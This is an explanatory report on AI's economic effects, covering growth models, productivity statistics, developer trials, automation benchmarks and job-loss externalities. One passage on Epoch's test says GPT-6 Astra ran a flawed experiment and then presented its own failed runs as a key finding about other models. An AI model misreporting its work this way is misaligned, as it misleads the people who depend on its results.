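For most of history, more output meant more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output further. This feedback loop broke around 1900, when people in richer countries began having fewer children. AI systems that do research could restore it, because a company can use its profits to build more of them.

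Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the next phase of the automation that began with steam and electricity. They find that growth could explode if machines took over every task in production and research, but that a few tasks that are hard to improve could limit growth.

Ideas also get harder to find. In the estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu use, doubling research effort eventually multiplies productivity by 2^0.32, an increase of about 25%. Suppose a fully automated economy doubles all its machines and AI workers, including its AI researchers. That doubles output, and better technology raises it another 25%, to 2.5 times its original level. The next round of investment is more than twice as large as the last, so growth speeds up.

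The loop works even if production has diminishing returns, for example because land is scarce. Growth accelerates as long as doubling the machines and AI workers would raise output by at least 60% with no improvement in technology. In the formulas, output then becomes infinite on a particular date. This is impossible in a real economy, so some limit missing from the formulas would have to slow growth first.

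An AI company might run a smaller version of the loop inside its own data centres. Better algorithms would let it run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers would find still better algorithms. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes how past progress could show whether this growth would be explosive. If the quality of algorithms has tripled while research effort has doubled, the returns to research are more than offsetting its growing difficulty. But if each experiment depends on the result of the last, a thousand researchers can't do in one day what one does in a thousand days.

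In the 2026 revision of their review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would sharply raise growth by itself, but automating research alone might not. New designs, such as one for a better power station, don't raise output until someone builds them.

Commercial incentives could also weaken the loop. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models an economy in which an invention makes money only until the next one replaces it. In the model, AI makes ambitious research easier but also speeds up replacement, so past a certain level of automation firms may prefer small, safe improvements. The paper cites a study of scientific publishing from 1980 to 2025 in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6%. More research output therefore doesn't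 reliably indicate that important discoveries are coming faster.

### The weak-links reply

Charles Jones of Stanford, who co-wrote the scenarios to 2030, doubts that growth will accelerate quickly. He points out that an ordinary computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet US growth stayed near 2% a year. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) describes his argument.

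He attributes this to weak links, which are tasks that stay slow or costly and so limit total output however cheap the other tasks become. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, even though its other parts worked.

In a hypothetical clinic, every patient needs one hour of diagnosis and one hour of nursing. The staff work a total of 80 hours a day and treat 40 patients. Then AI makes diagnosis free and instant. The clinic can now treat 80 patients a day if all the staff can nurse, but still only 40 if the diagnosticians can't. Improving the diagnostic AI further wouldn't raise the number in either case.

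### The elasticity of substitution

Most tasks aren't tied together so rigidly. With unlimited free diagnosis, the clinic might catch illnesses earlier and need less nursing. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 in the rigid clinic. If one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to another and people respond by using 5% more of it relative to the other, σ is 0.5.

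When σ is below 1, making some tasks free raises output only up to a limit. If those tasks made up a share s of all costs and nobody changes jobs, output is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)).

If everyone who did the free tasks moves to the remaining ones and does them equally well, output rises by a further factor of 1 ÷ (1 − s). The table shows the maximum output as a multiple of its old level.

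| σ | Half of tasks free, workers stay | Half free, workers move | 90% free, workers stay | 90% free, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 16 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Both sides of the debate use this mathematics. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output would rise a hundredfold if AI did 90% of tasks, σ were 0.5 and workers moved to the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, set σ at 0.3 and assume that nothing else changes. On those assumptions, making software, which is about 2% of the US economy, unlimited and free would raise output by less than 1%. Doing the same for all cognitive work, about a third of the economy, would raise output by 19% (the paper gives 18%).

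That last figure is low partly because the former office workers contribute nothing to the rest of the economy. If they moved into the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by 78%. The true figure is probably between the two.

The value of σ is also disputed. Researchers usually measure how easily firms substitute capital for labour, which isn't quite the same as substitution between tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 and think values below a third are perhaps implausible. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many estimates that average 0.3. They add that the true σ between tasks should be lower than such estimates, because firms also respond to high wages by giving machines tasks that people used to do.

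They also use computers' share of income as evidence. Around 2000, about 4.3% of US business income went to the owners of computers and related equipment. That share has since fallen to 3.0%, even though the amount of computing has grown enormously. If σ is below 1, the price of computing should fall faster than its use grows, so people spend a smaller share of their income on it. This makes a limit likely, but the limit could still be high. In the last column of the table, moving from 0.3 to 0.5 raises it almost fourfold.

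The growth rate also depends on how fast output approaches the limit. A hundredfold rise over 80 years is growth of about 6% a year, while the same rise over 15 years is about 36% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think 30 to 40 years is about the slowest plausible transition. Even then, much of the growth would come near the end, because automating the last few human tasks removes the last bottlenecks.

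### How long the weak links might last

Jones and Tonetti also simulated an economy in which machines gradually take over both production and research. In one version, machines keep improving at the average pace of US business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

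These numbers come from a March 2026 draft marked as preliminary. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blogger's reply to Jones, describes a fastest scenario in which growth reaches 13% by 2040. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% by then, because they think automation will come sooner than Jones allows.

The simulations differ mainly in how quickly machines take over the work that people still do. Let x be the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. By Jones and Tonetti's approximation, growth eventually explodes if

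(0.5 + 1.43x) ÷ 3 > 1.

Here 0.5 is the yearly percentage by which people get better at their tasks, 1.43 comes from setting σ at 0.3, and 3 is the economy's initial growth rate. The threshold is therefore about 1.75% of remaining tasks a year. The slow version starts at 1.7% and the fast one at 4%.

The slow version is so close to the threshold that a small error could put it on the other side, and the data are rough. There is no historical record of how many tasks machines performed, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate it, which they call a "heroic measurement". Halving the resulting automation rate lowers their minimum estimate of how much faster machines have improved than people from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

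Some tasks may never be automated. Jones and Tonetti's examples are running a kindergarten classroom and helping a confused elderly patient with dementia through the night. If such tasks make up 5% of the total, unlimited automation of the other 95% multiplies output by about 3.6, assuming nobody changes jobs. After that, growth falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth won't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. If he is right, some of the biggest risks of frontier AI could arrive before its biggest gains, because someone who uses AI to break a single link, such as the financial system, can damage everything that depends on it.

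### Explosive growth despite bottlenecks

Jones's co-author Korinek also helped build a model that gives much faster growth. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy where research in one sector helps research in others. For example, better software helps engineers design better chips, which can then run more AI researchers. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

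In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5% of other research sends output toward infinity within six years. The six years start once AI can do all software research, so this is not a forecast for 2032.

Davidson and colleagues found that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads fast enough. The table above helps explain why. With σ at 0.3 and workers free to move, the limit on output is 2.7 times the old level when people do half the tasks and 27 times when they do a tenth. The limit rises by a factor of 2.7 each time the share of tasks people do halves. If that share halved every two years, the limit would rise by 64% a year, even with weak links holding output back throughout. A 30% annual rise would require machines to take over about 17% of the remaining human tasks each year, ten times the rate in Jones and Tonetti's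 slow simulation.

### What to watch

It may be a long time before GDP shows who is right. In Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, growth over the next 75 years is almost the same whether or not machines eventually do everything. Their fast simulation can be tested by 2030. If US growth is still near 2% then, that simulation is wrong, though growth could still explode later.

The rate at which machines take over human tasks is a better guide, especially if it includes physical work. A rate that stayed near 2% a year would support Jones's view, while a rate of 10% or more, with automation spreading from offices to building sites and hospitals, would support Erdil and Besiroglu's. The price of a robot that can do ordinary manual work is also a useful guide for the same reason.

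Spending on AI will also be informative once the data-centre boom settles down. If AI keeps getting cheaper and its share of national income falls, as happened with computers, weak links are limiting its effect on growth. If its share keeps rising while prices fall, AI is replacing other inputs on a large scale.

In AI research, the test is whether algorithms improve faster and faster while the chip supply stays fixed. If the AI researchers spend their time waiting for experiments to finish, computing power is limiting progress. Davidson and colleagues' result also depends on faster progress outside software, for instance in chip design and robotics.

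Finally, growth depends on how much supervision AI needs. If people have to check its work because it makes things up or pursues the wrong aims, the checking limits how far output can rise. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case in which a quarter of tasks stay with people for this reason and σ is about a third. Output could then rise at most eightfold, which over 20 years is growth of 11% a year. Research that made AI reliable enough to work unsupervised would raise that limit, so time spent on it could add to growth as well as delay it.

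## What has AI added to the economy so far?

By late 2026, AI had raised US output mainly through companies' spending on building it. Evidence that it makes workers more productive is much weaker. The two effects are easy to confuse because both raise GDP, but building a data centre does so even if nobody ever finds a good use for it. The forecasts in the previous sections are about automation, which adds to GDP only when people use the finished models to produce more, so a building boom does little to confirm them.

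### Spending on data centres

The Harvard economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), used the Federal Reserve staff's forecasting model to compare the actual US economy with one in which spending on data centres and their equipment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. He estimated that by the third quarter of 2026 the boom in this spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3% and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points.

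That is small compared with the spending. Companies were spending about $840 billion a year on data centres, computers and communications equipment, which was 2.5% of GDP and 1.3 percentage points above the old trend.

Imports explain most of the gap between 1.3% and 0.3%. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians add up all spending and then subtract what went on imports. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, of which $75 million goes on chips and other equipment from abroad. Investment rises by $100 million and imports by $75 million, so GDP rises by $25 million. Furman assumes the same 75% for the boom as a whole (about 90% for computers, 80% for communications equipment and 10% for construction), which gives

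1.3% × 25% ≈ 0.3%.

This may understate the American contribution. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and has them made abroad, so part of what looks like an import is American work. Epoch AI calculated in August that official figures understate US GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss value created by Nvidia and other companies that design chips without manufacturing them.

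The stock market boom has mattered about as much to the economy as the building boom. Seven companies account for roughly two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's launch, and shareholders who feel richer spend more. Furman estimates that the two booms together have raised GDP by about 0.6%, or $200 billion a year, and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. These are rough figures from a single model. In his notes on the simulations in *What If?*, Furman warns that the model tends to show small responses and can understate effects.

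The 0.6% is extra demand in an economy that had few idle workers, so much of the labour and money for data centres had to come from other uses. Private investment in everything except computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. AI may not have caused the whole fall, but higher interest rates, which the Federal Reserve uses to restrain demand, tend to reduce such investment. The boom has also made some things more expensive. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, found that prices of memory chips and other inputs had risen enough to lift overall inflation.

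In Furman's simulation, stopping data centre construction and erasing the gains in AI share prices lowers US growth by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter of a point in the year after, without causing a recession. The model handles the financial system poorly, so a real crash could do more damage. Either way, the lost growth would reflect the end of a spending boom and would not measure how much people could have produced with the finished data centres.

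### The official productivity figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that labour productivity (output per hour worked) in US businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. These are the revised figures of 8 December.

| Period | Growth in labour productivity, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
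| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| 2019 to 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone | 4.9% |

A single quarter is a poor guide, since estimates can change; a month earlier the Bureau had put growth in the same quarter at 3.6%. Growth over the full year was 2.4%, almost exactly the average since 2019, so it did not clearly accelerate as AI agents spread.

Productivity growth has improved since 2019, though. Output per hour has grown 2.3% a year instead of 1.5%, leaving it about 5% higher than it would otherwise have been. AI can't explain most of that gain, because ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022 and few people used such tools at work before then. Carollo and colleagues attribute the faster growth mainly to causes that predate generative AI.

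According to Feng (冯, 2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), Furman thinks AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, which would be roughly a tenth of the improvement. In November, Furman wrote that signs of higher productivity from AI were visible "if you squint", but "debatable and not large". The upward revision came a month later, but one strong quarter is little reason to change that judgement.

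Labour productivity also rises when workers get more equipment, or when a busy firm works its staff and machines harder. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a measure of total factor productivity that tries to remove both effects. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that this measure rose by 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity rose by about 2.5%. Such slow growth is hard to reconcile with a technology boom. But it doesn't contradict Furman's estimate, because half a point over almost seven years is also about 0.07 points a year.

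### Experiments with software developers

Experiments can isolate AI's effect, which national statistics can't do. Programming is the natural field to study because developers adopted AI early and the models are good at writing code.

The testing organisation METR ran a trial between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they already knew. The developers chose 246 tasks from their to-do lists, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), so a slowdown was likely but its size was uncertain. In Merali's experiment, by contrast, people finished short professional tasks much faster with a chatbot. Those tasks needed no background knowledge, whereas METR's developers knew things about their code that they would have had to explain to a model.

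METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers (ten of them from the first trial), more than 800 tasks and newer tools. The returning developers now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero.

Even these results probably understate the gain, for reasons set out in METR (2026). Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

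Leaving out a few tasks like that can hide most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks, on which AI saves 10% of the time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. AI reduces her total work from 38 hours to about 18, a saving of 52%. If she left the long task out of the experiment, the measured saving would be 10%.

Agents also make working time harder to measure, because a developer who runs two at once for an hour may record two hours of work. In its progress report, METR (2026) still concluded that recent models bring "material acceleration", but it is redesigning the study because it no longer trusts this method to show how much.

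Without good experiments, researchers have turned to records of output. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day into its products and tools in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred that AI had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree with him, and his inference assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If agents write longer programs to do the same thing, the gain is smaller than he inferred. Anthropic is also an extreme case, because it builds the tools and its staff have strong reasons to use them heavily.

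### Can models now do whole pieces of paid work?

The models have improved a lot since METR's trials. The Remote Labor Index tests whether an AI agent can complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, well enough for a paying client to accept. Human judges compare the results with a professional's work. When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

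In October 2026 Epoch AI tried the same thing on its own work. Its researchers gave six models 11 tasks that its staff do regularly, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles, and marked the results by the standards they apply to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In one case GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

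Stronger models arrived within weeks. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with those two models, which lead Epoch's overall index of AI ability, and four others. None of the six met the standard for an employee.

Work that meets 65% of the requirements doesn't save 65% of the time, because someone still has to check and fix it. Suppose a model drafts in minutes a report that would take an analyst ten hours. If she needs three hours to check the draft and four to fix it, she saves about three hours. A mistake like GPT-6 Astra's could take her longer to find than writing the draft herself. Once the model is reliable enough that nobody has to check its work, she saves nearly all ten hours. Epoch has already seen this happen with simple charts, which Fable 5.1 usually gets right the first time. Hong and colleagues dropped that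 task from the test for this reason, and Epoch now partly automates it.

AI models also vary widely in how much work they can complete. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that in a benchmark of simulated nine-hour workdays, Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. A simulated office is easier to standardise than a real one, so the exact scores matter less than the spread. National productivity depends on the models people use, and a firm with a cheap or year-old model may get very little of the benefit the best models offer.

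### Slow adoption

One explanation for the weak statistics is that AI's work is unreliable. Another is that most firms use AI very little or not at all, as Carollo and colleagues found, even though adoption is growing quickly.

Furman sorts firms into three groups. Most have barely started using AI. Some have assigned many people to find uses for it but have seen no results yet, so their productivity has fallen. Perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and become much more productive.

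Suppose the 10% of firms that have succeeded with AI produce 10% of output and have become 15% more productive. That adds 1.5% to national productivity. If firms producing another 20% of output have become 4% less productive while they experiment, that subtracts 0.8%, leaving a net gain of 0.7%. The gain would barely show in the national figures, even though some firms had become much more productive.

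Furman is optimistic because he thinks people use only a small part of what existing models can do, so productivity could keep rising even if the models never improved again. His view supports the earlier calculation that wider use of existing models could deliver a good part of the gains forecast for 2030, and is a reason to doubt that slowing the development of new models would stop productivity growth from AI.

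### The productivity J-curve

The productivity J-curve, named for its shape on a graph, is a pattern in which productivity first dips and later climbs. It comes partly from how statisticians count investment and output. They count a machine that a firm buys as investment, but if the firm spends a year retraining staff and redesigning its procedures, they count the hours as work and mostly don't count the know-how it gains as output.

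Suppose an insurer has 100 employees who handle 10,000 claims a month. It assigns ten of them to redesign the process around AI agents, and the other 90 handle 9,000 claims. Measured productivity falls by 10%, because the insurer has the same number of employees but settles fewer claims, and the redesign isn't recorded as an investment. A year later the ten return to claims, and all 100 employees handle 13,000 a month.

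In a July note, the Federal Reserve (2026) describes heavy investment before measurable gains as typical of general-purpose technologies, which, like electricity, change many industries at once. In February, however, Ma (2026) reported in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the economy was entering a "harvest phase". Productivity growth of 2.4% over the latest year only modestly supports that claim, since it is close to the post-2019 average.

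The J-curve is hard to test because it fits almost any data. Weak productivity could be the dip before a boom or a sign that the investment is failing. Data on individual firms would help distinguish the two. If the J-curve is right, firms that reorganised around AI in 2024 should by now be pulling ahead of similar firms that waited. If the early adopters are still behind after several years, their investment has probably failed.

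### Benefits that GDP leaves out

GDP counts what people pay for, so it misses most of the value of a free or very cheap service. If a tenant uses a free chatbot to write a letter that gets her deposit back, GDP doesn't change. If she would otherwise have paid a lawyer $200, GDP is $200 lower than it would have been, even though she is better off.

Earlier technologies brought large gains of this kind. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, cites studies that found big benefits to households from online shopping and good internet access. He also recalls the economist Paul Krugman's 1998 prediction that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine.

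No estimate of AI's uncounted benefit is solid enough to add to the GDP figures, but a rough calculation gives a sense of scale. If 100 million Americans each got $20 a month more from AI than they paid for it, the uncounted benefit would be $24 billion a year, or less than 0.1% of GDP. At $100 a month it would be $120 billion, or nearly 0.4%, which is slightly more than Furman's figure for the whole building boom. So the benefit could be worth having and still be far too small to make a weak productivity record strong. Harm that GDP misses, such as time lost to AI-written scams, would have to be subtracted from the benefit.

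### Comparing the record with the forecasts

We can't yet tell from the record which of the main forecasts is right. Acemoglu's estimate of a 0.7% rise in total factor productivity over ten years is about 0.07% a year. The Bureau's December revision raised the level of labour productivity by about 0.3%, or more than four years of that gain. If Acemoglu's estimate is exactly right, the gain will be undetectable in the national figures for a long time.

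The larger forecasts have hardly begun to diverge from his. Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios for 2030 are nearly identical up to the middle of 2026, so weak productivity so far is no evidence against the dramatic ones. Workers' share of business output fell to 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the Bureau's series began in 1947. All three scenarios predict a fall, but many other things can also lower that share.

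Explosive growth is not under way. Business output rose by 2.6% over the latest year, whereas in the faster of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth exceeds 6% by 2030. Furman expects labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year. After a decade, output per hour would be about 10% higher than if growth had stayed at 1.5%, which is a large gain by historical standards. But productivity growth has already averaged 2.3% since 2019, mostly for reasons other than AI. Even if Furman's forecast comes true, economists will need evidence from individual firms and jobs to work out how much of the gain AI produced.

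## Who loses when work is automated, and is that an external cost?

Automation can raise a country's output and still leave some of its people poorer. Economists usually treat a laid-off worker's loss differently from pollution, because the money she loses goes to other people, such as the firm's owners and customers. Her loss still seems to fit the definition of an external cost, since she didn't choose the change and nobody compensates her for it.

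A worker who loses wages to automation suffers what economists call a pecuniary externality, meaning harm that reaches people through prices or wages. When a shop replaces its bookkeeper with software, part of her lost wage pays for the software, and the rest stays with the shop or reaches its customers as lower prices. Pollution is different because nobody gains what the victims lose. If a factory poisons a river, the fishermen lose their catch and nobody else gets the fish. Bakers suffer a pecuniary externality when a better bakery opens across the street, but few people would ban the new bakery for that reason.

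Adding up the wages lost to AI therefore doesn't give its cost to society, because the sum leaves out the matching gains. To show that firms automate too much, a critic has to explain why the losses exceed the gains. Economists have described several situations in which they do.

### Workers who can't borrow

Losing a job usually hurts most in the first few years, before the worker has retrained or settled into a new occupation. If she could borrow against her future earnings, she could spread the loss over her working life, but banks rarely lend to unemployed people on that basis. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) showed that firms automate too fast when workers can't borrow this way.

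Suppose a firm can automate a woman's job now or in a year. Waiting would cost the firm $21,000 in profit and save her $20,000 in wages, so automating now looks slightly better overall. But she is about to fall behind on her rent, and would give up $26,000 next year to have that $20,000 now. The firm would wait in return for about $22,000 next year. Both would gain if she agreed to pay the firm $24,000 next year, but she can't credibly promise to pay and nobody will lend her the money, so the firm automates now.

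Beraja and Zorzi studied this problem with a model of the US economy fitted to wages by occupation since 1980. Without government action, half of the eventual automation happens within 16 years. The best policy they found delays that point to year 22 by taxing investment in automation. The tax starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25, when most workers have had time to move.

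This policy of slowing the use of automation benefits workers in the automated occupations as much as a 0.80% increase in consumption would. Other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%, leaving an overall gain of 0.20%. That gain is modest, and evidence for slowing the use of automation doesn't by itself support slowing AI research. The data also come from earlier technologies. If AI displaced people faster, more of them would run short of money at once, and the case for delay would probably be stronger.

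### Layoffs that shrink other firms' sales

Laid-off workers also spend less, and much of what they stop spending would have gone to firms other than the one that dismissed them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, modelled what happens when every firm ignores this effect on the others. Converted into dollars, one of their illustrative cases works like this:

- Seven competing firms each employ 100 people at $50,000 a year.
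- AI can do any of these jobs for $15,000, which saves the firm $35,000.
- Installation gets harder as a firm automates more. It costs almost nothing for the first job and $50,000 for the last.
- A laid-off worker replaces 30% of her old income through a new job or benefits, so she loses $35,000.
- Workers spend half their income on the seven firms' products. Each layoff therefore costs the seven firms $17,500 in sales, or $2,500 each.

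A firm deciding for itself counts the $35,000 it saves by automating a job and the $2,500 it loses in sales. It keeps automating until installing AI for one more job would cost the difference, $32,500, which happens at 32,500 ÷ 50,000 = 65% of jobs. If the seven firms decided together, they would count all $17,500 in lost sales. They would then stop when installing AI for one more job would cost 35,000 − 17,500 = $17,500, which happens at 17,500 ÷ 50,000 = 35% of jobs.

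| Per firm, compared with no automation | All firms automate 35% | All firms automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Saving on wages after paying for AI | $1,225,000 | $2,275,000 |
| Installation | −$306,250 | −$1,056,250 |
| Lost sales | −$612,500 | −$1,137,500 |
| Change in profit | +$306,250 | +$81,250 |
| Change in workers' income | −$1,225,000 | −$2,275,000 |

Owners and workers are both better off at 35%, but no firm has a reason to stop there alone. If one firm stopped at 35% while the other six went on to 65%, it would still suffer most of the lost sales, and its profit would be $143,750 lower than if nobody had automated.

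Competition makes the problem worse. A monopoly would automate 35% of jobs, whereas firms in an industry with hundreds of competitors would automate almost 70%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on each automated job equal to the sales other firms lose because of it. In this example, the tax would be $15,000 a year and would bring automation down to 35%. A universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) would help the workers but leave automation at 65%, because people would receive it whether or not a firm had replaced them. Retraining would reduce the problem by helping people recover more of their income. If their new jobs paid better than the old ones, firms would automate too little.

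The result depends heavily on who spends the money that firms save. Each layoff costs a worker $35,000 and saves the firm $35,000, before the cost of installing the AI. In the basic model, neither the firm's owners nor the people who install the AI spend any of this money on the seven firms' products. If they all spent half their income on those products, as the workers do, sales wouldn't fall at all. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider owners who spend part of their profits in the industry, but they still assume that none of the installation money is spent there. By their formula, if owners spent half their profits in the industry, automation in this example would fall only from 65% to 61%.

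The model also holds firms' output fixed, so prices fall when people spend less. Customers whose income comes from elsewhere then pay less for the same goods, and the table leaves out their gain. In a real slump, firms would cut production, but a central bank could respond by lowering interest rates.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, because cheaper production would normally raise profits. They acknowledge that layoffs have not been large enough to produce this pattern. Workers' share of US business output is at a record low, which is hard to reconcile with a general collapse in profits.

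### Taxes that favour machines

Tax law can also lead firms to automate too much. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) argue in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that US tax law does. According to MIT Sloan, they estimate that labour was taxed at an average of 25% in recent decades, while the tax on capital such as equipment and software fell to 5% in the 2000s and 2010s. Brookings, which published the paper, gives a higher figure for labour, more than 28.5%.

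Suppose a person would do a job for $40,000 and a machine could do it for $45,000. A 25% tax raises the cost of employing the person to $50,000, and a 5% tax raises the cost of the machine to $47,250. The firm chooses the machine and saves $2,750, while the government collects $7,750 less in tax. If the person then stops working, the country has spent $45,000 on a machine to save time that she valued at $40,000, which leaves it $5,000 poorer even if she doesn't mind losing the job.

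If she moves to another job, the country can come out ahead instead, because an employer who pays $50,000 for her, including tax, presumably expects at least $50,000 worth of work. The Tax Foundation, another think tank, makes this objection about self-checkout machines, pointing out that the argument leaves out what cashiers do after the machines replace them.

Acemoglu and colleagues calculated that replacing the US tax system of the 2010s with ideal taxes would have raised employment by 4.02% and the labour share by 0.78 percentage points. The same may not hold elsewhere. *Automation and Taxation* (2021) found no evidence that changes in the tax system had driven excessive automation in Europe. Where taxes do favour machines, a government can fix the problem by changing the taxes, without slowing AI development.

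### Call centres

Customer service is one of the first places to look for job losses because chatbots can already answer many routine questions. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that the software firm Salesforce replaced 4,000 customer-support staff with AI agents. But one company's cuts are a poor guide to the whole industry, because other firms may be hiring.

The contact center industry is still growing in the Philippines, where workers answer calls for many foreign companies. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) reports an industry association's count of 1.68 million full-time workers, up 4%. The wider outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and earned $40 billion, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026). But its revenue is growing faster than its workforce. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) describes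 job growth as slowing while export revenue keeps rising.

Cuts like Salesforce's are compatible with growth in the Philippines, because companies may be cutting staff in expensive countries and sending some of the remaining calls to cheaper ones. AI may make this easier. In Fortune (2026), the economist Emma Harrington suggested that better language tools let people trade labour across borders more easily. An early AI feature that translated eBay listings had a similar effect on goods, raising international exports by 17.5%. If offshoring helped by AI explains the growth, Filipino workers are gaining from AI for now, but they could lose their jobs once it can handle whole calls reliably.

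### Young workers in the United States

The best-known evidence of harm to workers comes from US payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that use ADP for payroll. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect, then compared employment in each group before and after ChatGPT appeared.

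Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed occupations grew by about 4%.

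The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, with little sign of extra layoffs. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks. Where they use it to help with their work, employment is flat or rising. Base pay shows little effect.

The 19% figure is a gap in employment between two groups of occupations, not the share of these young people who are out of work because of AI. A graduate who can't find a job in customer support and becomes a nursing assistant widens the gap twice, because she lowers employment in the exposed group and raises it in the other. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2%. But employment grew in every older age group, so moves between occupations don't fully explain why young workers did worse.

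Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms. AI probably explains some of the decline, but nobody knows how much.

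### Denmark's conflicting results

Danish researchers can check which employers use AI, whereas the American study has to infer it from people's occupations. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers and workplaces that used chatbots with similar ones that didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release. By December 2024 they could rule out average effects on earnings and hours larger than 2%.

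They also found that young people's employment in exposed occupations was falling in Denmark, as in the United States. But it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, which is a reason to doubt that AI was the cause.

In September 2026, economists at Denmark's central bank reached a different result in *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026). They compared firms that first used AI in 2023 with firms that didn't use it, measuring each firm against its own earlier growth trend. Relative to firms without AI, those with AI had fallen about 6% behind their trend after two years and 11% behind by late 2025.

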